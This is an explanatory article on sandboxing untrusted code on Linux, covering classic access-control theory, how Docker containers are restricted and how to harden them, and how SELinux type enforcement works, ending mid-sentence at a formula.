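# Sandboxing untrusted code with Docker containers and SELinux policies

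## What does it mean to sandbox untrusted code?

Sandboxing means running a program in an environment that limits what it can read, change or contact. People do it when they have to run code they have no particular reason to trust, such as a package from a public repository, a plugin, or a script that an AI model wrote. Two widely used tools for this on Linux are Docker, which runs programs in containers (groups of processes with a restricted view of the machine), and SELinux, which enforces access rules that an administrator sets and that ordinary users and their programs cannot change.

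External code is code that a system's operator did not write or review, including code from an AI model. Most of it is harmless, but the operator doesn't know which parts are, and most organisations can't afford to find out. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) thought that writing or auditing every program in-house would be an "unbearable economic burden", and their example was a file-sorting program from a contractor.

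Suppose an analyst receives a data-analysis script from a stranger. The script must read the files in `/srv/data` and write its results to `/srv/out`, but it does not need network access. The analyst wants to run it and be sure that it only reads those files and writes those results.

### What a program can do once it is running

When the analyst starts the script, Linux creates a process, which is a running program with its own region of memory. The process can do any computation within that region, but it cannot reach the disk, the network card or another process's memory on its own, because the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls them. The processor enforces this division. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the basic mechanism, a single bit in the processor's state. Only a program that runs with the bit on can change the registers that determine which memory is accessible. The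 kernel runs with the bit on, and everything else runs with it off.

A process has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, to use anything outside its own memory. To read a data file, the script first calls `open` with the file's path and the kind of access it needs. If the kernel allows this, it returns a number that stands for the open file, which the script then passes to `read`. Contacting a remote server takes other system calls but follows the same pattern. This makes it easier to limit a program, since nearly all the harm it could do to the rest of the machine has to go through the kernel.

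On an ordinary system, though, the check at that gate depends mostly on who the user is. Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, calls it a fundamental flaw that a program on most systems inherits all the access rights of the user who runs it. The analyst's account can read the analyst's private keys and saved passwords, so the script can too. It can also delete the analyst's home directory, or send the contents of `/srv/data` to a server abroad. The script doesn't have to break into anything to do this, because the kernel grants its requests as coming from the analyst's account.

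### Faulty, malicious or taken over

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, argues that the first step in building a secure system is to define the threats it has to withstand. The result is usually called a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting and what an attacker can do. Saltzer and Schroeder sort the possible damage into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use. For the analyst, this means that the script might leak the data or the keys, alter files it shouldn't touch, or fill the disk and tie up the processor until nobody else can work.

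How it comes to do so can differ a good deal.

The code may simply be faulty. For example, a clean-up step at the end of the script might delete the wrong directory because of a mistake in a path. Modest precautions help here, such as a library that refuses to delete anything outside `/srv/out`. Anderson found that the commercial systems of his day had controls of about this strength, because their designers assumed that any violation would be accidental.

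The code may instead be malicious. Jordan uses the standard term, Trojan horse, for a program that does something useful but also has hidden functions that exploit the rights of whoever runs it. For example, the script could draw correct charts while also copying the private keys. The protective library no longer protects the user, because hostile code can skip it and make the system call directly. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) raised this objection to safety measures that replace library functions in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*. A leak is also harder to notice than a fault. Lampson (1973) observed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that wrong answers remain as evidence of a faulty program, but a program that leaks data usually leaves no evidence.

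In the third case, which people forget, the script is not malicious, but someone has crafted one of its input files to trigger a bug in the code that reads it, and the process then executes the attacker's instructions. Goldberg and colleagues worried about this in the web browsers of the 1990s, which handed downloaded documents to separate viewing programs. One of these, ghostscript, had more than 60,000 lines of C and implemented a full programming language with access to the file system. Older versions let a hostile document start processes and read or write the user's files. A careful review of the stranger's script would therefore not rule out this kind of attack. If the files in `/srv/data` come from outside, even a script that the analyst wrote could end up executing an attacker's instructions.

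The kernel can't distinguish these cases, because an `open` call on a private key is the same whether a typo, a thief or a poisoned data file produced it. A sandbox that holds against deliberate attack also holds against accidents, but not necessarily the reverse, so it makes sense to design for the hostile case even when nobody suspects the stranger of anything. A sandbox can't make the charts correct. In *Advanced Topics in Operating Systems*, lecture notes for a Berkeley course, Brewer (1998) asks only that a broken program can't hurt anything as a result.

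### Least privilege and the reference monitor

What the script should be able to do is decided by the principle of least privilege. As Saltzer and Schroeder state it, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They also recommend starting from no access and listing what to permit, rather than starting from full access and listing what to forbid, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A script that lacks a permission it needs stops with an error, and the analyst fixes the list. With a list of prohibitions, if the analyst forgets to include something dangerous, such as access to a file of cloud credentials, the script runs normally and nobody notices the mistake.

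The principle of least privilege is simple, but listing the exact permissions a program needs is harder. An analyst may want a script only to read `/srv/data` and write to `/srv/out`, with no network access, but the script also has to load an interpreter and its libraries, use some memory, and perhaps create temporary files. Each of these is an additional permission.

Something then has to enforce the list. Anderson's panel gave the idea its classic form, the reference monitor. Think of a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or other object, where each cell holds the permitted kinds of access. The reference monitor is the mechanism that checks every attempted access against the table. Anderson set three requirements for it:

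- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs, with no access that goes around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel applied this standard to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. This broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would break the third requirement instead, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long. On tampering, the report simply noted that several teams had tried to break into GCOS III and succeeded.

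Linux also has trouble meeting the third requirement, because its kernel is far larger than GCOS III ever was. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on, since a flaw in it exposes everybody, but containers on one machine share a whole kernel. The checks are still useful, but nobody can certify them in Anderson's sense, and an attacker who finds a kernel bug may be able to bypass the table altogether. Researchers still use the scheme despite these limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, treating the model as the untrusted user and the surrounding software as the kernel.

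### Who may change the rules

A reference monitor enforces whatever the table contains, so the protection it provides depends largely on who can edit the table. Under discretionary access control, a file's owner can change who has access to it, as with ordinary Unix file permissions. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and the programs they run cannot change.

Jordan's example shows why the difference matters for external code. A user called Doe keeps sensitive data in a file, DOESFILE, and has set its permissions so that only Doe can read it. Another user, Drake, wants the data and writes a useful utility with a hidden function. Drake also creates a file, DRAKESFILE, that Doe's programs may write to and Drake may read, then recommends the utility to Doe. When Doe runs it, the utility has Doe's rights, so it can read DOESFILE and copy the contents into DRAKESFILE.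 The permissions allow every step, so Doe loses the data despite having set them correctly.

A mandatory rule can add two levels, sensitive for Doe and DOESFILE and non-sensitive for Drake and DRAKESFILE. The rule forbids reading anything above one's own level and writing to anything below it. When Doe runs the same utility, it starts at Doe's level, so it can still read DOESFILE, but the system blocks it from writing to DRAKESFILE. Even if Doe carelessly opened DOESFILE's permissions to everyone, Drake could not read it.

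Because the rule stops Doe from writing anything to a non-sensitive file while working at the sensitive level, it also blocks harmless messages such as a lunch invitation. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that somebody would have to judge when information could safely move down a level, but they left it to future research to work out how to build that judgement into a system.

They said the main reason for interest in mandatory rules, which they called nondiscretionary, was the need to use complicated programs from outside suppliers safely, more than the threat of disloyal employees. They suggested running the two kinds of control side by side and allowing access only when both permit it. Linux with SELinux follows that pattern, since a request must pass both the ordinary file permissions and the SELinux rules.

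### Confinement

Denying the script access to the analyst's keys is fairly simple in principle. Protecting the data in `/srv/data` is harder, because the script has to read it. Lampson named this the confinement problem, which is how to let a borrowed program work on data without letting it pass the data to anyone except its caller.

The simplest leaks on Lampson's list are direct. The program may keep the data it collects and return it the next time its owner runs it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send a message to another process. Other leaks are less obvious. If the program's owner receives a copy of the bill for its services, the program can encode data in the amount. If the system prevents anyone from opening a file that another program is writing to, a program can hold a file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and a second program can read the bits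 by trying to open it. A program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read the message from changes in how slowly the machine runs. Lampson called paths of this last kind, which were not built for communication, covert channels.

Total isolation would close all of these channels, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because a program that can't call anything, even the operating system, is of little use. He proposed letting the caller determine everything that goes into such a channel, for instance by fixing the bill in advance or slowing the program down so that its timing reveals nothing. Where that is too burdensome, one can settle for limiting how many bits per second get through. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder thought complete confinement on a shared machine was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

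Disabling the network closes by far the widest channel out of the analyst's sandbox, but `/srv/out`, where the script is allowed to write, is also a channel. If the analyst sends the finished charts back to the stranger, any data the script hid in them goes too.

### An early sandbox

Sandboxing untrusted code roughly means running it in a restricted environment, within which it can run freely. Goldberg and colleagues gave the word this meaning in 1996, when they built a working sandbox called Janus. They took the term from earlier work on keeping untrusted modules apart within a single program's memory.

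Janus ran as an ordinary process next to the untrusted one and used a Solaris debugging facility that lets one process watch and stop another's system calls. It first read a policy file and built a table of what to do for each system call. It then started the untrusted program with limited memory and cleaned-up environment variables. Whenever the program made a call that needed checking, Solaris suspended it and woke Janus, which checked the call and its arguments and then allowed the call or made it fail. Janus refused anything the policy did not explicitly allow. If the program started a child process, Janus monitored the child too.

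In Janus's notation, the file part of the analyst's policy would look roughly like this:

```
path allow read /srv/data/*
path allow read,write /srv/out/*
```

The policy would also need lines that allow access to the interpreter and the shared libraries. It needs no line to deny network access, because Janus blocks every connection that the policy does not list.

Once Janus had approved an `open`, it did not need to inspect later `read` and `write` calls on the same file, so the most frequent calls ran at full speed. Goldberg and colleagues timed two viewers on nine films and seven PostScript documents, fifty times each with Janus and fifty times without, and found no significant slowdown. The whole system was about 2,100 lines, short enough for an outsider to read, which partly meets Anderson's third requirement, though the kernel underneath still had to be trusted. The researchers acknowledged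 that they had done only simple checks of its security and asked others to look for flaws. They also said it suited only programs that need few privileges, such as the analyst's script. A web browser is much harder to sandbox because it keeps caches and constantly needs the network.

They considered putting the new protection in the kernel but decided against it, because users would have needed an administrator to install it and a bug in the new kernel code might have given an attacker control of the entire machine. Docker and SELinux both depend on checks inside the Linux kernel, so they have the same risk from kernel bugs. But the kernel can apply its rules to any process on the machine without a separate monitor for each one.

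## What does a Docker container restrict?

Docker creates a container by starting an ordinary process and applying several Linux kernel features to it, each of which limits what the process can reach. How strict these limits are depends on the settings, and the defaults favor letting existing software run unchanged.

Docker starts a container from an image, which is a set of packaged files. Suppose the analyst builds an image named `analysis` that contains a Python interpreter, some libraries and the stranger's script. The shortest command to run it is `docker run analysis`. The script then runs as a process on the analyst's machine (the host) and makes its system calls to the host's kernel.

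### From the command to the process

The `docker` program is a client that runs with the analyst's rights. It sends requests to the Docker daemon, a background program that normally runs as root. It uses a Unix socket, a special file through which programs on the same machine exchange messages. Docker describes `docker run` as equivalent to two requests, one that creates the container and one that starts it. The container doesn't receive the analyst's environment variables unless the analyst passes them with `-e`, so a cloud password stored in one of them doesn't reach the script by default.

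The daemon looks for the image on the host and downloads it if it is missing. It then passes a full description of the container to containerd, a second root daemon, which manages running containers. For each container, containerd starts a small helper process called a shim, which runs runc, also as root. According to Datadog's *The runc executable should be audited, if applicable*, runc creates the namespaces and control groups. It also mounts the image's files, gives up the privileges the container shouldn't have and installs the system-call filter. Finally, it replaces its own code in the new process with the Python interpreter. After that, runc is no longer running, but the shim keeps running to collect the script's output and exit status.

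None of the script's code runs until the restrictions are in place. But by then, several programs with root privileges have handled the image and the settings, and a bug in any of them could undo the restrictions. Docker lists the daemon among the main things to review, partly because it unpacks images that may come from untrusted sources.

### Namespaces

According to Red Hat, namespaces determine what a process can see, and control groups restrict the resources it can use. Docker normally gives each container six namespaces of its own.

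The mount namespace matters most to the analyst. Inside it, `/` is the image's own file tree, which doesn't include the host's home directories. If the script calls `open` on the path of the analyst's private key, the kernel finds no such file, even if the key's permissions are set incorrectly.

In the container's PID namespace, process numbers start again from 1, and the script can see only the processes in that container. The script can't send a signal to the analyst's browser or attach a debugger to it, because the browser has no process number in that namespace.

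The network namespace gives the container its own network interfaces, addresses, routing table and ports. The script can't listen on the host's network card or take over a port that a host program uses. It can still reach the internet because Docker connects the container's interface to a virtual switch on the host.

The IPC namespace separates shared memory segments, semaphores and message queues, which databases and scientific programs use to exchange data quickly. The UTS namespace gives a container its own hostname and domain name, so it can't rename the host. A private cgroup namespace hides the host's tree of control groups, so the container sees its own group as the top.

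Linux also has a user namespace, which can map root in the container to an ordinary user on the host, but Docker doesn't use it by default. Some parts of the kernel have no namespace that would isolate them. Docker gives the system's date and time and the kernel keyring, which stores cryptographic keys, as examples. If a container could change the clock, it would change it for the host and every other container, so Docker has to block the attempt another way.

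### Control groups

A control group is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel measures and limits together. If the processes in a container go over their memory limit, the kernel kills one of them. If they use up their share of processor time, they have to wait. A limit on the number of processes stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine can't start anything else.

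These limits address denial of use, the third kind of damage in the threat model, but only if somebody sets them. They don't keep data secret. Docker's *Running containers* explains that a container has no memory or processor time limits by default, so with plain `docker run analysis`, a faulty loop in the script could exhaust the host's memory.

The one control group default that matters for secrecy is the restriction on devices. A container can't access the host's disks or cameras unless it is started with a flag that explicitly allows it.

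### Capabilities

The default user in a container is root, unless the image or the command names another. On a traditional Unix system this would settle the matter, since root can do anything. Linux, however, divides root's rights into separate units called capabilities, which the kernel can switch on and off independently, as Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* describes. Docker's documentation lists 41 of them, and a default container keeps these 14:

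| Capabilities kept | What they allow |
|---|---|
| CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, FSETID | Change the owner of any file, ignore file permissions, and keep special permission bits when modifying a file |
| SETUID, SETGID, SETPCAP, SETFCAP | Switch to any user or group, and change the capabilities of processes and program files |
| NET_BIND_SERVICE, NET_RAW | Listen on ports below 1024, and build network packets by hand |
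| MKNOD, SYS_CHROOT | Create device files, and change the root directory |
| KILL, AUDIT_WRITE | Send signals to other users' processes, and write to the audit log |

The 27 capabilities that Docker withholds include the most dangerous ones. SYS_MODULE would let the script load its own code into the kernel, SYS_PTRACE would let it trace arbitrary processes, and SYS_TIME would let it set the clock. SYS_ADMIN allows many administrative operations, including mounting file systems. In Docker's example, `mount` fails with "permission denied" even when run from a root shell in a default container.

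The default list of 14 capabilities is still longer than it needs to be. A script that reads some files and draws charts needs none of them. Docker's security page suggests denying raw network packets, new device files and changes of file ownership because most containers don't need them, but the defaults permit all three. The device rules make MKNOD, which permits new device files, less serious than it sounds, since a device file is useless if the kernel refuses to open it. Red Hat points out that runc's specification keeps only AUDIT_WRITE, KILL and NET_BIND_SERVICE.

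### System calls and kernel files

Capabilities limit only what root may do, and any process can reach plenty of risky kernel code without them. Docker therefore also installs a seccomp filter, which the kernel runs at every system call. The filter can check the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. Docker's default profile refuses every call it does not list, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice, and a refused call returns an error to the program.

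According to Docker's documentation, the default seccomp profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The documentation's table of significant blocked calls has since grown to 55 entries, some of which are blocked only with certain arguments. The table includes calls that load kernel modules (`init_module`), start a new kernel (`kexec_load`), reboot the machine, change the clock or use the kernel keyring (`keyctl`).

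For many of these, the missing capability would have stopped the script even without the filter. For others, the filter is the only barrier. One is `unshare`, which creates new namespaces. An ordinary user can usually create a user namespace without any capability. Inside it, that user gains a full set of capabilities over the new namespace and can reach kernel code that is normally open only to root. Datadog Security Labs ran `unshare` in a standard Docker container and got "Operation not permitted", then switched off the filter and ran it successfully. Docker also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for input and output, because attackers could use flaws in it to break out of containers.

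Docker's default seccomp profile now blocks `socket` calls for AF_ALG, the kernel's cryptographic interface, because a 2026 flaw (CVE-2026-31431) let a process raise its privileges inside a container. On some processor architectures, programs can also open sockets through an older call, `socketcall`. The profile blocks this call entirely, because it passes its arguments through a pointer to memory that seccomp can't follow. An earlier attempt to block obsolete kinds of socket failed because of this limitation, as Cormack explained in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*.

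The kernel exposes some of its controls and readings as files under `/proc` and `/sys`, so programs can use them without special system calls. Docker makes some of these files read-only and hides others. In a copy of the engine's source that NetApp publishes, `/sys` and five paths under `/proc` are read-only. One of the five is `/proc/sys`, which holds kernel settings, and another is `/proc/sysrq-trigger`, where root can crash the machine by writing a single letter.

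The runtime hides a file by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` over it, and a directory by mounting an empty read-only file system over it, according to Apache Mesos, another system that runs containers. Moby, the open-source project behind Docker's engine, lists twelve hidden paths. They include `/proc/kcore`, which exposes the machine's memory, and a directory of processor energy readings, from which a program can infer something about what other programs are computing.

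The list of blocked paths covers only those that someone has thought to add, and people found several of them one at a time, perhaps by accident. A user noticed that a container could read `/proc/asound` and tell whether somebody on the host was playing music. Until 2018, containers could also write to `/proc/acpi` and switch the host's Bluetooth on or off, though a Moby developer noted that SELinux already prevented this where it was enabled.

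### What the defaults leave open

The shared kernel is the largest remaining exposure, since Docker's default filter allows well over 200 system calls. O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls it a single point of failure. More flags can reduce how much kernel code the script can reach, but only a separate kernel, as in gVisor or a microVM, puts most of the host's kernel out of reach.

Docker also leaves the network open by default. Docker's *Networking overview* states that a container on the default network has internet access whenever the host does, with no further configuration. Containers on that network can also reach each other by address. If the analyst runs the script with the defaults and gives it `/srv/data`, nothing prevents it from sending the data to an outside server. The private keys are safe because they aren't in the container, but Lampson's confinement problem remains unsolved.

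A bind mount makes a host directory appear inside the container, writable by default. The namespaces and the image's file tree don't protect this directory, because its files are the host's own. Careless mounts are common because mounting the whole home directory is easier than finding out which folders a program needs.

Without a user namespace, root in the container is also root on the host, because user ID 0 means the same in both places. This matters when the container has a bind mount. Suppose the script runs as root with the default capabilities and has `/srv/out` mounted. It can leave a program there that belongs to root and has the set-user-ID bit, which makes a program run with its owner's rights. On most file systems, anyone on the host who later started that program would run the untrusted code as root, outside the container.

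### User namespaces and rootless mode

A user namespace breaks this link by translating user numbers. The administrator reserves a range of unused numbers on the host, such as the 65,536 starting at 231072. With Docker's `userns-remap` setting, user 0 in the container becomes user 231072 on the host, user 1 becomes 231073, and so on. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* explains that the container's root has no privileges on the host. The set-user-ID program from the example would belong to user 231072, so running it would not give anyone root's rights.

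User remapping has drawbacks, which may be why it is off by default. The daemon keeps separate storage for remapped containers, so existing images seem to disappear when an administrator turns it on. Remapped containers can't share the host's process or network namespace. The administrator also has to set the ownership of mounted directories in advance, because a directory such as `/srv/out` must now be writable by a user with a six-digit ID. Docker prefers running the program as an unprivileged user, and suggests remapping for software that has to be root inside its container.

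Even with remapping, the daemon runs as root. Rootless mode runs both the daemon and the containers inside a user namespace that belongs to an ordinary user, which limits the harm from a flaw in the daemon or the runtime (Docker, *Rootless mode*). An attacker who takes over the daemon gets that user's rights instead of root's.

Rootless mode can still leave the analyst's own files exposed. According to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, user 0 in the container corresponds to the host user who runs Docker. If the analyst runs Docker from a personal account, a script that escapes as the container's root has the analyst's rights, so it can read the private keys, which were the main thing to protect. Other users in the container correspond to user IDs from the reserved range, which own nothing of value. Rootless mode therefore protects the machine from the analyst's containers, but to protect the keys,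 the analyst still needs to run the script as a non-root user or run Docker from a separate account.

Rootless mode can also silently ignore resource limits. Docker's *Tips* says that rootless mode ignores flags such as `--memory` unless the host uses version 2 of control groups (cgroup v2) and systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems. Even then, an ordinary user can typically limit only memory and process counts, and an administrator has to enable other limits. If `docker info` prints `none` next to "Cgroup Driver", the limits have no effect.

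### The Docker socket and `--privileged`

Two common settings remove most of the protection, and people often use them just to make an error message go away.

Build servers and monitoring tools often need to start other containers, and a quick way to allow this is to mount the daemon's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, into their own container, which Docker's `--use-api-socket` flag does. If the stranger's script found the socket in its container, it could send the daemon a request to start a second container as root, with the host's entire file system mounted at `/host`. The daemon, which runs as root outside any container, would start it, and the script could then use the second container to read the analyst's keys or change the host's passwords. Giving the first container no capabilities and a strict filter wouldn't prevent this, because the script only needs to send a message. Mounting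 the socket read-only doesn't help either, since a process can still connect to it and send requests.

For the same reason, Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon. Administrators often add people to the `docker` group so that they don't have to type `sudo`, and on an ordinary installation everyone in that group can become root in the way just described.

The `--privileged` flag grants a container all capabilities, turns off the seccomp filter and the SELinux or AppArmor confinement, gives access to every device on the host, and makes `/sys` and the control groups writable. The namespaces remain but hide little. The script could mount the host's disk from its device file and edit any file on it. Docker warns that such a container is not a securely sandboxed process and can get a root shell on the host. Rootless mode reduces the damage because, as Red Hat notes, the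 container still can't do more than the user who started it.

A program that needs an extra capability or device usually needs only one, which `--cap-add` or `--device` can grant. However, Docker's default seccomp profile adjusts to the container's capabilities, so adding SYS_ADMIN to permit a single mount also allows system calls that the profile would otherwise block.

### A hardened command for the analyst's script

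This command gives the script roughly the access it needs and little more:

```
docker run --rm --pull never \
  --user 1500:1500 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m \
  --network none \
  --memory 2g --memory-swap 2g \
  --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/data,dst=/srv/data,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/out,dst=/srv/out \
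  analysis python3 /app/script.py
```

`--rm` deletes the container's file system when the script ends. `--pull never` stops Docker from downloading an image if the local `analysis` image is missing. By default, Docker would look for an image of that name in a public registry and run whatever it found.

`--user 1500:1500` runs the script as user and group 1500 instead of root. The user ID doesn't have to exist in the image, and on the host it should own only `/srv/out`. The analyst's user ID would be a poor choice, because a script that escaped the container would have the analyst's rights.

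`--cap-drop ALL` removes the 14 default capabilities. A non-root process has no active capabilities, but it could gain some by running a set-user-ID program such as `su`, if the image contains one. If Docker drops a capability before the container starts, no program in the container can regain it.

`--security-opt no-new-privileges` makes the kernel ignore the set-user-ID bit, so the script can't gain privileges through programs like `su` and `sudo`. Without this option, the script could still use `su` to run as user 0, which can write to files that belong to root even with no capabilities.

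`--read-only` prevents the script from changing the image's programs and libraries or filling the host's disk through the container's own file system. Many programs need scratch space, so `--tmpfs` provides 64 megabytes of it in memory. The `noexec` option stops the script from saving a compiled program in `/tmp` and starting it directly, but the Python interpreter can still run Python code saved there.

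Docker's *None network driver* shows that `--network none` leaves the container with only a loopback interface. Processes in the container can use it to connect only to each other, so the script can't send data to a server, fetch further instructions, or probe other containers or the host's services. This is probably the most valuable flag in the command for the analyst.

`--memory 2g` caps a container's memory at two gigabytes but still allows another two gigabytes of swap, the disk space that the kernel uses when memory runs short. Adding `--memory-swap 2g` limits memory and swap combined to two gigabytes. `--pids-limit 100` stops fork bombs by limiting the container to 100 processes and threads. The older `--ulimit nproc` setting counts all of a user's processes across containers, so one container can use up another's allowance.

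`--cpus 2` limits the script to the equivalent of two processors, but not how long the script runs. If the script loops forever, the analyst has to end it with `docker stop`, which signals the process to exit and, by default, kills it after ten seconds if it is still running.

The script can reach the analyst's files only through the two directories mounted with `--mount`. It can write to `/srv/out`, but the `readonly` option prevents it from changing `/srv/data`. The shorter `-v` flag would also work, but if the analyst mistypes a host path, `-v` silently creates an empty directory there. On a host with SELinux, both directories also need labels that let the container use them. None of the flags limits how much the script writes to `/srv/out`, so the script could fill the disk unless that directory has its own partition or quota.

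The command has no seccomp flag because Docker applies its default filter unless someone has disabled it for the whole daemon. If the script needs something more, such as a cache in a home directory, it will most likely stop with an error about the path, and the analyst can then decide whether to add another small `--tmpfs`.

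## How does SELinux decide what a program may do?

SELinux adds a second check to the Linux kernel, after the ordinary file permissions. Every process, file, socket and other object has a label, and the kernel refuses access unless the policy allows it for the two labels involved. The policy is a set of rules that the machine loads when it starts. The rules apply to root too, so they still restrict a container's root user when that user is also root on the host.

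### Type enforcement

Most SELinux rules follow a scheme called type enforcement, which Boebert and Kain published in 1985 while designing a secure computer with Honeywell. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted their paper. The paper's main example is a printer that must only produce pages with the correct secrecy marking at the top and bottom. A program called the labeller adds the markings, and a driver then prints the pages. Other programs on the machine may be hostile, so they must not be able to skip the labeller or change the markings afterwards.

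Earlier designs ranked data by trustworthiness and let information flow only from higher ranks to lower ones. Boebert and Kain showed that this doesn't work for the printer. If marked and unmarked pages have the same rank, a hostile program can alter the markings. If marked pages rank higher, the labeller has to move information upwards, so it needs an exemption from the rule. They replaced the ranking with a table that has a row for each group of programs, called a domain, and a column for each kind of data, called a type:

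| Domain | Unmarked pages | Marked pages |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | read, write | nothing |
| Labeller | read | read, write |
| Printer driver | nothing | read |

The second column shows that only the labeller can write marked pages, whatever the user programs contain. A second table lists which domains can start programs in which others. User programs can start the labeller, and the labeller can start the driver, but user programs can't start the driver directly. Boebert and Kain still had to verify the labeller and the hardware that enforced the tables, but not the user programs, which makes the scheme attractive for external code.

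### From Flask to Linux

SELinux takes its structure from Flask, a security design that Spencer, Smalley and colleagues built into an experimental operating system and described in *The Flask Security Architecture* (1999). Flask separates making a decision from enforcing it. A component called the security server holds the policy and makes the decisions. Object managers, the parts of the system that manage files, processes and sockets, enforce those decisions. An administrator can therefore change the policy without anyone rewriting the file system.

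The US National Security Agency (NSA) then moved the design to Linux. *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, by Loscocco and Smalley, explains that the security server there is another part of the kernel. The agency released a prototype on 22 December 2000. In the announcement, *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site*, Loscocco (2000) presented the prototype as an example of how to confine any process, including one that runs as root. He also said that it didn't try to fix existing flaws in Linux, so the risk from kernel bugs remained.

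The NSA proposed SELinux to the kernel's developers in 2001, but several other security projects were competing with it. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, preferred a general interface that any of them could use. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework, LSM. It places calls, known as hooks, at many points in the kernel where a process is about to access something. A module such as SELinux or AppArmor supplies the functions the hooks call. Linux 2.6, released in 2003, included both LSM and SELinux.

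### One file access, step by step

Suppose the stranger's script runs directly on the host, without Docker, and tries to open `/srv/data/sales.csv` for reading.

1. The script makes the `open` system call. The kernel follows the path and finds the file's inode, its internal record of the file.
2. The kernel checks for errors and then applies the ordinary permissions. If they refuse the access, the call fails here and SELinux plays no part.
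3. Just before granting access, the kernel reaches an LSM hook and calls SELinux.
4. SELinux looks in the access vector cache (AVC), which stores earlier decisions. It searches for the process's label, the file's label and the class of object, in this case a file.
5. If the cache has no entry, the security server works out the answer from the policy and the AVC stores it.
6. If the answer includes every permission the script needs, the file opens. Otherwise the call fails, and the kernel normally writes an audit record of the denial.

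The stored answer is an access vector, a row of bits with one for each permission in the class. It includes permissions the script hasn't requested yet, so if the script later tries to write to the file, SELinux can find the answer in the cache. The kernel represents labels as short integers, so a lookup doesn't need to compare long strings.

Janus, a sandbox from 1996, intercepted system calls, and Wright and colleagues point out that this approach is open to race conditions. After the monitor approves a harmless path, another process may replace the file with a link to a private key before the kernel opens it. An LSM hook avoids this because it runs after the kernel has found the inode and receives that inode directly.

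SELinux can only refuse what ordinary permissions would allow. Wright and colleagues kept the hooks restrictive, partly because the kernel rejects many requests early, and letting a module overrule those refusals would have required many more hooks. They made an exception for capabilities, which exist to override ordinary permissions, but SELinux can only withhold a capability from a process that already has it. So if a file's permissions exclude the script's user, no SELinux rule can give the script access. If the script runs as root and has the capability to ignore file permissions, SELinux still checks whether the script's domain may both use that capability and read that type of file.

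When a call fails, the error doesn't show whether ordinary permissions or SELinux blocked it, since both usually produce "Permission denied". The audit log helps, but Red Hat's *Using SELinux* notes that it records no SELinux denial if ordinary permissions blocked the call first. An analyst who corrects the file's permissions may then run into an SELinux denial. Policy writers can also suppress log records of denials they consider harmless.

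On an ordinary Unix system, a process that has opened a file for writing can keep writing even after the owner removes its permission. Spencer and colleagues wanted policy changes to affect files that were already open, so SELinux checks permissions again when a process reads or writes. Loscocco and Smalley had not yet solved the problem for files mapped into a process's memory.

### The four parts of a label

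The command `ls -Z` shows the labels of files, and `ps -Z` shows those of processes. The script and its data file might have these labels:

```
system_u:system_r:script_t:s0          (the process)
system_u:object_r:script_data_t:s0     (the file)
```

The first part is the SELinux user, which is separate from the Linux user. The administrator maps Linux accounts to SELinux users, and many accounts can share the same SELinux user. The mapping can restrict people as well as services. For example, according to Red Hat, someone whose account maps to `user_u` can't run `sudo` or `su` by default.

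The role comes second and links users to domains. Oracle's *Administering SELinux Security Context* explains that the policy authorises each user for certain roles, and each role for certain domains. Files don't need a role, so they all have the placeholder `object_r`.

SELinux bases most of its decisions on the third part, the type. A process's type is also called its domain, so `script_t` corresponds to a row in Boebert and Kain's table and `script_data_t` to a column. The last part, the level, can separate processes and files even when their types are the same.

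SELinux attaches a label to the file itself, not to its path. A bind mount gives a host file a second path inside the container, but the label is the same through both paths. Unless the policy specifies another type, a new file takes the type of its directory, so a chart that the script creates in `/srv/out` gets that directory's type.

### Reading an allow rule

This rule lets the script read its data:

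```
allow script_t script_data_t:file { getattr open read };
```

The source type, `script_t`, is the domain of the process. The target type, `script_data_t`, is the type of the object it accesses. The object class, `file`, follows the colon and means an ordinary file. The permissions in braces let the process look up the file's size and other attributes, open it and read it. The rule doesn't include `write`, so the script can't change its input.

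The class matters because different objects support different operations. A rule for ordinary files gives no access to a disk's device file, even if somebody has given the device file the same type. Some operations also need more than one permission. Loscocco and Smalley give the example of deleting a file, which requires `remove_name` on the directory and `unlink` on the file. A rough policy for the analyst's two directories therefore has four rules:

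```
allow script_t script_data_t:dir  { getattr open read search };
allow script_t script_data_t:file { getattr open read };
allow script_t script_out_t:dir   { add_name search write };
allow script_t script_out_t:file  { create getattr open write };
```

The script also needs access to the Python interpreter and its libraries. It can create charts in `/srv/out` but can't delete them. It can't use the network either, because no rule allows it to create a socket.

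Anything the rules don't mention is denied because of how the security server calculates its answer. It starts with no permissions and adds those that matching rules grant. A rule can name a type or an attribute, which is a named group of types. The blog ImperialViolet (2009) follows the calculation through the kernel's source code. If A(s) contains the source type and its attributes, A(t) contains the target type and its attributes, and R(a, b, c) is the set of permissions that rules grant from a to b for class c, then:

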